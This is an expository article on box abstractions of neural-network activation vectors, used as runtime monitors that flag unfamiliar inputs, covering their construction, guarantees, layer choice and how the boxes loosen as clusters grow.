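# Box abstractions of neural activation vectors and how they loosen as clusters grow

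## What a box around activation vectors is

A box abstraction replaces a finite set of vectors with the smallest axis-aligned box that contains them all. For neural networks, these are usually activation vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its answer. An engineer runs the network on its training data and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron as the limits of ordinary behaviour. A monitor, a program that runs beside the network, then checks the activation vector of every new input and rejects the network's prediction if any value falls outside these limits. Such monitors take little computation to build and run, but they can miss an input unlike anything in the training data if its activation vector falls in a part of the box that contains no training vectors. Adding more vectors can enlarge the box but never shrink it.

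### Activation vectors, and why a classifier always answers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. A layer with *d* neurons therefore turns every input to the network into a list of *d* numbers. This list is the input's activation vector at that layer, and it is a point in *d*-dimensional space.

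*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses a toy network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and two outputs. The input (0.8, 0.3) produces the activation vector (0.7, 0.6) in the middle and (0.69, 0.61) at the output. The network is a classifier with one output neuron per class. It assigns each input to the class whose neuron has the largest value, which here is class 1.

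A classifier chooses the class with the largest output value, so it assigns a class to every input, even one that belongs to none of the classes. In the same toy network, the input (0.3, 0.25) produces outputs of 0.289 and 0.281, so the network again chooses class 1, by a margin of 0.008, and is wrong. A network that sorts handwritten digits will assign a digit to a photograph of a shoe. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) starts from the observation that a classifier must by definition output one of its training classes, while safety-critical uses need a way to output "do not know".

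A network's confidence can stay high for unfamiliar inputs. Classifiers usually report confidence through the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each output and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These numbers only compare the classes with one another, and ordinary training does nothing to lower them for unfamiliar inputs. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then ran them on 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the predicted digit had a probability between 0.95 and 1. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single pair of datasets, so it illustrates the problem but is not a general rate. Henzinger and colleagues found a similar pattern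 in a network with three known classes of clothing. Its outputs for a fourth, unknown class tended to gather where the outputs for the known classes did, at or near points where at least one class has probability zero.

Box monitors therefore use the activation vector, often from a layer shortly before the output. This only helps if the vectors carry information that the final answer lacks. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that, near the output, inputs produce similar vectors if they belong to the same class and different vectors if they don't. Where this holds, the vectors of a class occupy a limited region of the space, and the monitor needs some description of that region.

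### Abstraction and intervals

A new input almost never reproduces a recorded vector exactly, so the monitor needs a rule that generalises from a finite number of recorded vectors to the space around them. One such rule is abstraction, which comes from program analysis, the branch of computer science that derives facts about programs without running them. An abstraction replaces a finite or complicated set with a simply described, usually infinite one. It is an over-approximation if it contains everything in the original set, and in most cases it contains other points too.

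Checking array indexes is a typical use of intervals. A program that reads the 101st entry of a list with 100 entries has a fault, and an analyser should prove that this cannot happen in any run. Because the analyser cannot try every run, it computes an interval that is certain to contain every value the index can take, and checks whether the interval fits the list. Miné (2017) explains in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* that the proof is valid only if the bounds cover all possible executions, and that approximation occasionally causes an alarm about a correct program.

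*A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces the use of intervals to Radhia Cousot. At a summer school in 1973, she saw Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct with conditions he invented by hand, and she thought of calculating the conditions instead. Intervals made this feasible. *Static determination of dynamic properties of programs* (Cousot and Cousot, 1976) presented the resulting interval domain, which represents a variable's possible values by a lower and an upper bound. The smallest interval around a set *X* of numbers is [min *X*, max *X*]. A program with several variables has one interval for each, and the combinations of values that lie within all the intervals form a box.

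### The tight box

The step to neural networks consists in treating each monitored neuron as a variable. Let *X* be a set of *n* activation vectors with *d* coordinates each. The tight box of *X* is

B(*X*) = { *y* : *aᵢ* ≤ *yᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* for every *i* from 1 to *d* },

where *aᵢ* is the smallest and *bᵢ* the largest value that coordinate *i* takes among the vectors in *X*. The box is tight because no interval could shrink at either end without losing one of the vectors. Other names for the same object are hyperrectangle and interval abstraction. The term "box abstraction" itself varies a little: Wu and colleagues apply it to a single tight box, while Henzinger and colleagues apply it to a union of several.

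A box in *d* dimensions is stored as 2*d* numbers, a minimum and a maximum for each coordinate. A layer of 40 neurons therefore needs 80 numbers, however many vectors the box encloses. Building the box from *n* vectors takes O(*dn*) steps, because the builder compares each coordinate of each vector with the current minimum and maximum. It can process the vectors one at a time and discard each one afterward. Checking a new vector takes O(*d*) steps, because the monitor compares each coordinate with its two bounds, and it can stop at the first violation.

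Wu and colleagues give an example with five vectors in two dimensions. Three are on the left of the plane, at (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8), and two are further right, at (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3). The first coordinate runs from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0, so the tight box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. The point (0.9, 0.9) lies in this box, so a monitor using the box would accept it just as it would accept a vector from the training data. But the point is about 0.61 from the nearest of the five vectors, (1.0, 0.3), whereas each of the five is within 0.42 of another.

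This happens because the box keeps the range of each coordinate but drops the connection between them. Among the five vectors, a high first coordinate always comes with a low second one, and the box does not record that. Cousot calls abstractions of this type Cartesian, because they disregard any relation between variables. Cheng and colleagues draw the same situation with two neurons whose values rise and fall together, so that the normal vectors form a slanted ellipse. A point can lie within the normal range of both neurons and still be well outside the ellipse.

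### Subsets, unions and lists of boxes

If every vector in *X′* also belongs to *X*, then the tight box B(*X′*) lies inside B(*X*), because adding vectors to a set can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum in any dimension. Adding vectors therefore never shrinks a box, and how fast the box grows depends on the data.

The other property concerns unions. The smallest interval that contains both [*a*, *b*] and [*c*, *d*] is [min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*)], and for boxes the same rule applies in each coordinate. The resulting box generally also contains many points that are in neither of the original boxes. Miné gives a minimal example in which the sets {0} and {2} combine into the interval [0, 2], which also contains 1. This is the smallest interval that contains both sets, but it is larger than their union. For boxes, the result equals the union only if one box contains the other, or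 if the two have the same interval in every coordinate but one and their intervals in that coordinate overlap or touch.

A list of boxes therefore describes a set more precisely than one box does. Splitting the five vectors into the first three and the last two gives the boxes [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. Their areas are 0.05 and 0.04, and the single box has area 0.72, so the pair covers one eighth of that area and still contains all five vectors. The point (0.9, 0.9) is in neither box, so a monitor that accepts only vectors inside some box on the list would now reject it. By the subset property, a list built this way never covers anything outside the single box.

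Program analysts use the same technique. Miné describes a program in which a variable starts between 10 and 20 and may then change sign. A single interval for the outcome has to be [−20, 20], so an analyser using it cannot rule out zero. With two intervals, [−20, −10] and [10, 20], the analyser can immediately prove that the variable is never zero. In a monitor, extra precision is useful only up to a point, because a list with one box for every training vector would accept only those exact vectors. Builders therefore use a clustering algorithm to group nearby vectors and compute one box per group.

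### Observed boxes and propagated boxes

Boxes carry a much stronger guarantee in another line of research on neural networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) starts from a region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most a small amount ε. This region is a box, and interval bound propagation computes a new box from it at each layer. For the weighted sums of a layer, with weight matrix *W* and constants *c*, a box with centre *μ* and half-widths *r* becomes a box with centre *Wμ* + *c* and half-widths |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is *W* with all minus signs removed. For an increasing function such as ReLU, the new bounds are the function's values at the old lower and upper bounds. The final box contains every value that any input in the region can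 produce, including inputs that have never been run through the network.

But propagation makes the box loose for a different reason. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, a first layer copies it into two neurons, and a second layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but propagation returns [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies as separate intervals, each [0, 1]. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) distinguishes the optimal box, which is the smallest one around the region's true outputs, from the layer-wise box, which step-by-step propagation produces. For networks without functions such as ReLU, the optimal calculation multiplies the weight matrices together before taking absolute values, so opposite terms can cancel, as they do in this example.

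A monitor's box is built from observed activation vectors rather than computed from a region of inputs, so only the vectors used to build it are guaranteed to lie inside. A new photograph of a familiar class may well produce a vector just outside the box, even if it differs only slightly from a training image. For a monitor, "tight" therefore means that the box fits the recorded vectors exactly, whereas researchers on bound propagation call a bound tight when it is close to the full set of reachable values.

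A safety proof and a runtime monitor can use the same box. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that builds a box around the observed vectors of some middle layer, with a small margin, and then tries to prove that no vector in the box leads to an unsafe output. This is easier than proving the entire network safe, because the proof starts at the middle layer and can ignore the many input pixels. The proof applies only if the activation vector stays in the box, so the monitor checks this while the system runs. Empty space in the box is less of a problem here than in detecting unusual inputs. It makes the proof harder to find, because the proof has to cover the empty parts too, but once found, the proof applies to every vector the monitor accepts, whatever input produced it.

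### False alarms, misses and how authors count them

A monitor that detects unusual inputs can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it rejects a normal input, meaning one from the distribution on which the network was trained. A miss occurs when it accepts an input from outside that distribution, often called an out-of-distribution input. Enlarging a box can only make the monitor accept more inputs, which may remove false alarms but may also add misses. In program analysis, by contrast, loose intervals cause false alarms, because the analysis raises an alarm when an over-approximation includes a forbidden value.

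Papers use the word "positive" inconsistently. Henzinger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues call a rejection positive, so their false positive is a false alarm and their false negative is a miss. Much of the machine-learning literature on unusual inputs instead calls normal inputs positive, so a false positive is an unusual input that gets through. Definitions of an error also differ. Henzinger and colleagues include wrong predictions on known classes, so if the network mistakes a 4 for a 9 and the monitor accepts the result, they record a false negative even though the input was normal.

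A plain box either accepts or rejects each input, so it has one rate of false alarms and one rate of misses. Many other detectors give each input an anomaly score, and the user chooses the threshold above which the detector rejects. Two common measures for comparing such detectors are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of unusual inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, and lower is better. If a detector rejects 500 of 10,000 normal inputs and accepts 3,000 of 10,000 unusual ones, its FPR95 is 30%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but accepted inputs count as positives here, so FPR95 is a rate of misses. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random unusual input has a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, with ties counting half, and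 random guessing gives 50%. To compute either measure for a box monitor, its builder first has to replace the yes-or-no output with a score, such as the factor by which the box would have to grow to contain the vector.

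## Building a monitor and choosing what it watches

Henzinger and colleagues turned the tight box into a complete monitor in 2019, and later box monitors keep most of their procedure.

### From training data to boxes

The builder needs a trained network, a labelled dataset and a layer to watch. The dataset is normally the network's own training data, although another one will do. For each class, the builder then takes three steps:

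1. Run the inputs of the class through the network and record their activation vectors at the watched layer. Keep only the vectors of inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Divide these vectors into clusters with the k-means algorithm, adding clusters until a further one brings little improvement.
3. Compute the tight box of each cluster and store it in the list for that class.

Clustering is optional. Leaving out misclassified inputs is not essential either, though it reduced misses in the experiments of Henzinger and colleagues. (Wu and colleagues keep the misclassified vectors as a second reference.)

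While the system runs, the network predicts a class for each new input, and the monitor reads the activation vector during the same pass. The monitor then checks only the boxes of the predicted class. If at least one contains the vector, it accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it issues a warning. An unusual input whose vector falls in a box for the digit 0 therefore passes only if the network also predicts a 0.

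Most of the computing time goes into clustering. For MNIST on a laptop, clustering took 159 seconds on average, and building the boxes took less than 8. Checking all 10,000 test images took 2.1 seconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds per image.

### A worked example

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has two inputs, two neurons in the watched layer and two outputs. Their conference slides give the weights. For an input (*x₁*, *x₂*), the watched neurons compute

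*v₁* = ReLU(−0.2*x₁* + 0.8*x₂*) and *v₂* = ReLU(0.3*x₁* + 0.6*x₂*).

The output for class A is 1.1*v₁* + 0.2*v₂*, and the output for class B is 0.1*v₁* + 0.8*v₂*. The network classifies all nine training inputs correctly:

| Class | Input | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) |
| A | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) |
| A | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) |
| A | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) |
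| B | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) |
| B | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.30) |
| B | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.27) |
| B | (0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.30) |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | (0, 0.39) |

With one cluster per class, the box for class A is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] and the box for class B is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39].

The slides then show two new inputs. The input (0.3, 0.7) produces the vector (0.50, 0.51) and the outputs 0.652 and 0.458, so the network predicts class A. The vector lies in the box for A, on its upper edge, so the monitor accepts. The input (0.2, 0.3) produces the vector (0.20, 0.24) and the outputs 0.268 and 0.212. The network again predicts A, but both coordinates of the vector are below the box's lower bounds, so the monitor rejects.

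The same network shows why it matters which class's boxes the monitor checks. The input (0.63, 0.534) produces a vector of about (0.301, 0.509), which is inside the box for A, near a corner with no training vectors. The outputs are 0.433 for A and 0.438 for B, so the network predicts B. A monitor that accepted vectors in any class's box would accept this prediction. The procedure of Henzinger and colleagues rejects it because the vector is far from the predicted class's box.

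### What the monitor guarantees

Henzinger and colleagues prove two properties of their monitor. The first is that it never rejects an input whose vector was used to build the boxes. Each of these vectors belongs to a cluster whose box contains it, and the network computes the same vector and class when given the input again. The guarantee does not cover training inputs that the network misclassified, because their vectors were not used to build the boxes.

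The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Each bound of a tight box is a coordinate of some training vector. That vector lies on the edge of the box, so a rounding difference in the last digit can put it outside. Wu and colleagues therefore list precise computation among the conditions for a successful monitor, along with enough data and a network that separates its classes well.

The other property is that the monitor raises no false alarms on new inputs once its boxes have converged. Henzinger and colleagues call the boxes converged if no further input of any known class would enlarge them. Suppose the network then correctly assigns a new input to class A. If the input's vector were outside the boxes for A, adding it would enlarge them, which contradicts convergence, so the vector must be inside and the monitor accepts the input. So an input rejected after convergence never belongs to the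 predicted class. It may come from an unknown class, or from a known class that the network has confused with another.

Nobody can confirm convergence from a finite sample, because the definition covers every possible input of the known classes, including those that nobody has collected. Suppose that one in 10,000 images of a class produces a vector outside the boxes. A random sample of 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no such image, so the boxes can stop growing long before they have converged. A long run without growth is evidence that false alarms are rare, but it does not rule them out. Waiting for convergence also has a drawback, because the boxes must eventually reach the most extreme member of each class in every coordinate.

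Henzinger and colleagues imitated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes, then running the monitor on the same test images. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because the boxes had been built to include those images. On these datasets, the monitor often still detected almost as many images of unknown classes as before, even though the boxes had grown. They judged that a collection of German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, had too little data for convergence, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

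Without convergence, a "genuine" warning may not indicate a misclassification, as an earlier monitor shows. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded only which neurons were active, meaning above zero, and rejected any pattern absent from the training data. They point out that an unseen pattern is always genuine, in the sense that the training data did not produce it. But on MNIST, 7.66% of ordinary validation images had an unseen pattern, and the network had misclassified only 10.7% of those images.

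Neither property limits how many unusual inputs the monitor misses. A box covering the entire space would satisfy both, since it would never reject a training input and could never grow, but it would accept every unusual input. Henzinger and colleagues therefore suggest running another detector in parallel. They tried this with a threshold on the softmax probability but found no combination that was clearly better.

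The network itself can also cause a miss. In the worked example, all coordinates of the training inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The input (2, −0.4) is far from them, but it produces the vector (0, 0.36), and the network predicts class B. The monitor accepts the input because the vector is inside the box for B. Before ReLU, the first neuron's value is −0.72 for this input and between −0.08 and 0.04 for the training inputs of class B. ReLU turns −0.72 and most of the training values into zero, which removes the difference. A monitor that reads the values before ReLU would reject this input.

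Two recent methods read neuron values before the activation function. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) build their boxes from these values in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) record a range for each neuron and skip ReLU outputs, which they regard as degraded copies of the values before ReLU.

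### Which layer to watch

The choice of layer determines what information the monitor receives and the dimension *d*. The MNIST network of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, reused by Henzinger and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, ends with fully connected layers of 320, 160, 80, 40 and 10 neurons, so *d* ranges from 10 to 320 across these layers.

Builders usually prefer to monitor layers near the output. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers largely preserve the distances between raw inputs, and two images of the same object can differ greatly pixel by pixel. Later layers bring together inputs that the network treats alike, but they may discard the details that distinguish an unusual input from a normal one.

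Experiments have not produced a general rule for choosing which layer to monitor. Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors, one for each combination of the last four layers, ten classes and 12 clustering settings. For each layer, they compared precision (the share of rejections that were justified) with recall (the share of unusual inputs that the monitor rejected). The output layer gave the best results on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the fourth layer from the end was better than the last three in most cases. Both datasets consist of small greyscale images in ten classes, so even a modest change of task can change which layer works best.

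Choosing between neighbouring layers of similar size matters less. In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) added box monitors to an object detector, a network that locates and classifies objects in an image. They tried its last two hidden layers on street scenes, with two versions of the network and three collections of unusual objects. The later layer had the lower FPR95 in four of the six comparisons, and the two layers never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. They call the earlier layer the better choice for this dataset, but these figures do not support that.

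For detectors in general, the last layer is a reasonable default if the builder can watch only one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in seven kinds of image network. Instead of boxes, it used the confidence of a classification computed at each layer. Most networks detected unusual images best at the final layer. Intermediate layers rarely did better, and whether they did depended on the network.

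A builder can also watch only some of a layer's neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka select neurons by the derivative of the class output with respect to each neuron, because a large derivative means the neuron strongly influences the decision. In the last hidden layer, this derivative is the weight connecting the neuron to the output, if the output layer applies no further function. For the stop sign, they kept a quarter of 84 neurons. Their method of storing patterns becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. Boxes have no such limit, and Henzinger and colleagues watch every neuron in a layer. Dropping a neuron from an existing box removes two of its bounds, so the monitor accepts everything it did before and possibly more.

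### Watching several layers at once

Henzinger and colleagues build one monitor per layer and accept an input only if all of them accept it. Adding a layer can therefore only increase rejections, both justified and unjustified. If each of four monitors rejects 1% of normal inputs, the combination rejects between 1% and 4%, depending on how much their rejections overlap.

They tested whether the extra rejections are worthwhile by training the MNIST network on two to nine of the ten digits, using the remaining digits as unusual inputs, and trying every combination of the last three hidden layers. More layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional ones were correct. The last layer alone was precise enough when the network had been trained on many digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, the combination detected more than any single layer. This is possibly because a network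 trained to separate only two or three digits needs few features in its last layer, so an unfamiliar digit has fewer ways to differ from the known ones there. In their main experiments, they monitored the last four layers for MNIST, with 283 neurons in total, and the last five for Fashion-MNIST, with 602.

The alternative is to join the vectors of all watched layers end to end and build a single monitor for the combined vector. With one box per class, the two designs make identical decisions, because a box tests each coordinate separately, whichever layer it comes from. They differ when a class has several boxes. Suppose the inputs of a class form two groups, P and Q, with separate boxes in each of two layers. An unusual input might fall in box P at one layer and box Q at the other, a combination that no training input produced. Separate monitors accept this input, but a monitor for the joined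 vector rejects it, because its two boxes require P at both layers or Q at both. With *k* groups and *L* layers, separate monitors allow up to *kᴸ* combinations, while the joined monitor allows *k*.

Henzinger and colleagues concede that joining the layers' vectors is more precise, but they prefer a separate monitor for each layer. They argue that dependencies between layers matter less because each layer is computed from the one before, and that clustering works poorly on very long vectors. Yahiaoui and colleagues avoid the clustering problem by grouping the training inputs on a smaller set of features and then computing each group's box from the full joined vector.

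### Summaries of convolutional layers

The layers discussed so far are fully connected, meaning every neuron receives all values from the previous layer. Many image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel, with one value for each position. A layer with 64 channels, each a 32 × 32 grid, has 65,536 values.

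Shifts in position add to the difficulty caused by size. If an object moves a few pixels to the right, its high activations move to different positions too. A box with separate bounds for every position could then reject the shifted image even though the object is the same.

Yahiaoui and colleagues replace each channel with three numbers, computed before ReLU: the minimum over all positions, the maximum, and the fraction active (the share of positions with a value above zero). For a channel with the values −1, 0.5, 2 and −0.3 on a 2 × 2 grid, these are −1, 2 and 0.5. Rearranging the four values changes none of them. The method reduces the layer from 65,536 values to 192 coordinates, and small shifts have little effect. But the three numbers don't record positions, so the monitor may accept an image that contains familiar patterns in an impossible arrangement.

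Yahiaoui and colleagues also rescale each layer's list of minimums, its list of maximums, and the vector of the penultimate layer (the last one before the output), dividing each by its Euclidean length. They leave the fractions, which already lie between 0 and 1, unchanged. If all values in a layer double, the rescaled lists stay the same. The box then mainly limits the channels' relative strengths, which makes the monitor less sensitive to unusual inputs that differ only in overall strength.

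### Far and near unusual inputs

Yahiaoui and colleagues used these summaries to measure what convolutional layers add to the penultimate layer. They used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The unusual inputs far from the training data were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The near ones, which resemble the training data much more closely, came from the other CIFAR collection and Tiny ImageNet. They scored each input by counting the coordinates outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. The table shows the AUROC in per cent.

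| Watched layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Plus last convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Plus last two | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Plus last three | 95.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| Plus last four | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

On CIFAR-100, watching all four additional layers raises the AUROC for far inputs by 6.4 points and lowers it for near inputs by 3.4. More than half of the drop occurs with the first added layer, while the gain levels off after the third. On CIFAR-10, far inputs also become easier to detect, but the results for near inputs differ by little more than the reported variation between runs.

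Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the difference to the features that earlier layers detect. These layers respond to edges, colours and small textures, which distinguish a house number from a photograph of an animal but are much the same in photographs of two different animals. For near inputs, the additional bounds therefore contribute mostly noise. The scoring method may make this worse because it weights every coordinate equally. ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in its penultimate layer and 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so adding the three summaries of that layer raises *d* from 512 to 2,048. The penultimate layer, which is the most useful for near inputs on CIFAR-100, then supplies only a quarter of the coordinates.

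Choosing a summary involves a similar trade-off. For far inputs on CIFAR-10, the fraction active alone reaches 95.8%, compared with 94.5% for all features together. For near inputs on CIFAR-100, it reaches only 72.1%, compared with 77.5% for all features and 79.6% for the penultimate layer alone. Yahiaoui and colleagues chose the full combination as the most robust option. It is best in two of the four columns, which makes it a sensible compromise when the builder doesn't know what kind of unusual input to expect.

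Hinkamp and colleagues found a similar dependence in a Swin transformer, an image network built from repeated blocks. They recorded one range per neuron across all classes and counted the neurons outside their ranges. For astronomy pictures, watching 17,664 neurons inside the blocks gave an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 90.9% for 4,416 neurons at the ends of the blocks. For optical illusions involving animals, the smaller set did slightly better, with 99.2% against 98.9%. The two sets differ in both size and position, so the effects of size and position cannot be separated in this experiment.

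Detectors that don't use boxes can also benefit from additional layers. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining several layers improved AUROC by up to 4.41%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues gained most from combining three to six well-chosen layers, while longer combinations worsened results for some networks. The best combinations were similar for a given normal dataset but differed widely between datasets. A builder therefore has to compare candidate layers on the task at hand, using examples of unusual inputs. The table above shows that the best choice can depend on whether those examples are far or near.

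## How a box loosens as vectors are added

Once the builder has chosen the coordinates, the size of a tight box depends only on the vectors it encloses. Adding vectors can enlarge the box because a larger sample of the same kind of input contains more extreme values, and because a larger cluster may also include new kinds of input. Known formulas describe the growth from sampling, at least for one coordinate at a time, but the growth from a wider mix of inputs depends on what the mix contains.

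### The expected length of one side

Take one neuron and *n* inputs of the same kind, and treat the neuron's values as independent draws from one distribution. The side of the box in this coordinate is the largest value minus the smallest, which statisticians call the sample range. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a single draw is at most *x*. The point *x* lies between the smallest and the largest draw unless all *n* draws fall on the same side of it. The interval therefore covers *x* with probability 1 − *F*(*x*)ⁿ − (1 − *F*(*x*))ⁿ, and integrating over all *x* gives the expected side:

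E[side] = ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)ⁿ − (1 − *F*(*x*))ⁿ] d*x*.

For some distributions, it is quicker to find the expected side of the box from the gaps between consecutive sorted values. Kreider (2026) lists the expected gaps in *A Spacing Estimator*. If the values are uniform, meaning equally likely anywhere between two limits, each expected gap is 1/(*n* + 1) of the distance between the limits. There are *n* − 1 gaps between the smallest and largest values, so the expected side is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of that distance.

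For an exponential variable, whose density falls steadily from a peak at zero, the gaps between sorted values widen toward the tail. The expected gap just below the *i*-th smallest value is 1/(*n* − *i* + 1) standard deviations. The expected gaps between the smallest and largest values add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1), which is the harmonic number H(*n* − 1).

The normal distribution has no such short formula. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected side as 2*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*, where φ is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a value up to *x*. This is twice the expected maximum, because the distribution is symmetric. For large *n*, Cook approximates the expected side by 2Φ⁻¹((*n* − 0.375)/(*n* + 0.25)). The table gives the expected side for all three distributions, in standard deviations of the coordinate.

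| Vectors *n* | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 |

The uniform side is almost complete after 100 draws, because it cannot exceed the width of the distribution. The exponential and normal sides keep growing. With exponential values, a new draw exceeds the previous *n* with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and when it does, it raises the maximum by one standard deviation on average, however large *n* is. Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore adds about 2.3 standard deviations. Normal tails are thinner, so the gains shrink slowly, from 1.5 standard deviations between 100 and 1,000 vectors to 1.2 between 1,000 and 10,000.

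For very large *n*, the normal side approaches 2√(2 ln *n*), but this formula is inaccurate at realistic cluster sizes. *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*, an article from the statistics software company SAS, describes it as the crudest of three approximations and reports that all three converge slowly. At *n* = 100 it gives 6.1 instead of the true 5.0, and at 10,000 it is still 11% too high. The formula also understates how fast the box grows. In 40 dimensions, it implies that going from 100 to 1,000 vectors multiplies the volume by about 3,300, while the exact values give 29,000.

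These figures assume independent draws. If many inputs are near copies of one another, such as successive frames of a video, the box grows as though *n* were smaller.

### The tails of real activations

How fast a real box grows therefore depends on the tails of its neurons' activation distributions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured these tails in the penultimate layer of several image networks using excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, −1.2 for a uniform one and 6 for an exponential one. Two transformers were close to normal, with median values of 0.12 (ViT-B/16) and 0.24 (DINOv2). Swin-B, another transformer, and the convolutional networks had heavier tails, with medians between 1.0 and 2.1.

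The logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one, has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, which is within that range. Adding up Kreider's formula for its gaps gives a side proportional to 2H(*n* − 1). From 100 to 1,000 vectors, a logistic side therefore grows by a factor of 1.45, the same as an exponential side, while a normal side grows by a factor of 1.29. This suggests that boxes loosen faster in some architectures than in others, but the evidence is indirect. Shin and Kim measured each class after removing the 512 directions with the most variation, so their figures apply to combinations of neurons, whereas a box bounds each neuron separately. Two distributions with the same kurtosis can also have quite different extremes.

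*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examines how feature values are distributed. For in-distribution inputs, the distribution resembles the positive half of a normal curve in ViT-B-16 and ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), and a normal curve with a large share of zeros in ViT-L-16. These are judgements from plots, which show the bulk of a distribution better than the few extreme values that set a box's bounds.

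If a ReLU neuron's inputs are normally distributed around zero, about half of its outputs are zero. The box's lower bound for that neuron is therefore zero, and only the upper bound moves as vectors are added. The side is half as long as it would be before ReLU, but it still grows by a factor of 1.29 between 100 and 1,000 vectors.

### One vector can set a bound for good

A tight box gives extreme values far more influence than an average does. Suppose one coordinate is normally distributed across 1,000 vectors, so the box's side along it is about 6.5 standard deviations long. If a corrupted image then adds a vector whose value there is 20 standard deviations above the mean, the mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations, but the side grows to about 23, or 3.6 times its former length. Adding more vectors cannot shrink the box, and the box does not store the second-largest value, so removing the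 outlier requires going back to the recorded vectors.

If the image is extreme in only one coordinate, the box's volume also grows 3.6-fold. If the image is equally extreme in all 40 coordinates of a layer, the volume grows by a factor of about 10²².

Even without corrupted data, a small share of the vectors can determine the whole box. A box with 40 coordinates has 80 bounds, so at most 80 of 1,000 vectors set one, and deleting the other 920 or more would not change the box. This share grows with the number of coordinates. If the *d* coordinates are independent, each of the *n* vectors sets at least one bound with probability 1 − (1 − 2/*n*)ᵈ. For 1,000 vectors, that is 8% with 40 coordinates but 64% with 512, the width of the penultimate layer of ResNet-18. In a wide layer, most vectors are therefore extreme in some coordinate, and an ordinary-looking image can set a bound just as a corrupted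 one can.

### From one side to the whole box

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the expected volume in *d* dimensions is the expected side length raised to the power *d*, so when the expected side length grows by some factor, the expected volume grows by that factor to the power *d*. The following factors show how much the expected volume grows under these assumptions when a cluster goes from 100 to 1,000 vectors. They are illustrations, not measurements of a network.

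| Dimension *d* | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 13 | 40 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 29,000 | 2.5 million |
| 320 | 320 | 5 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10⁵¹ |

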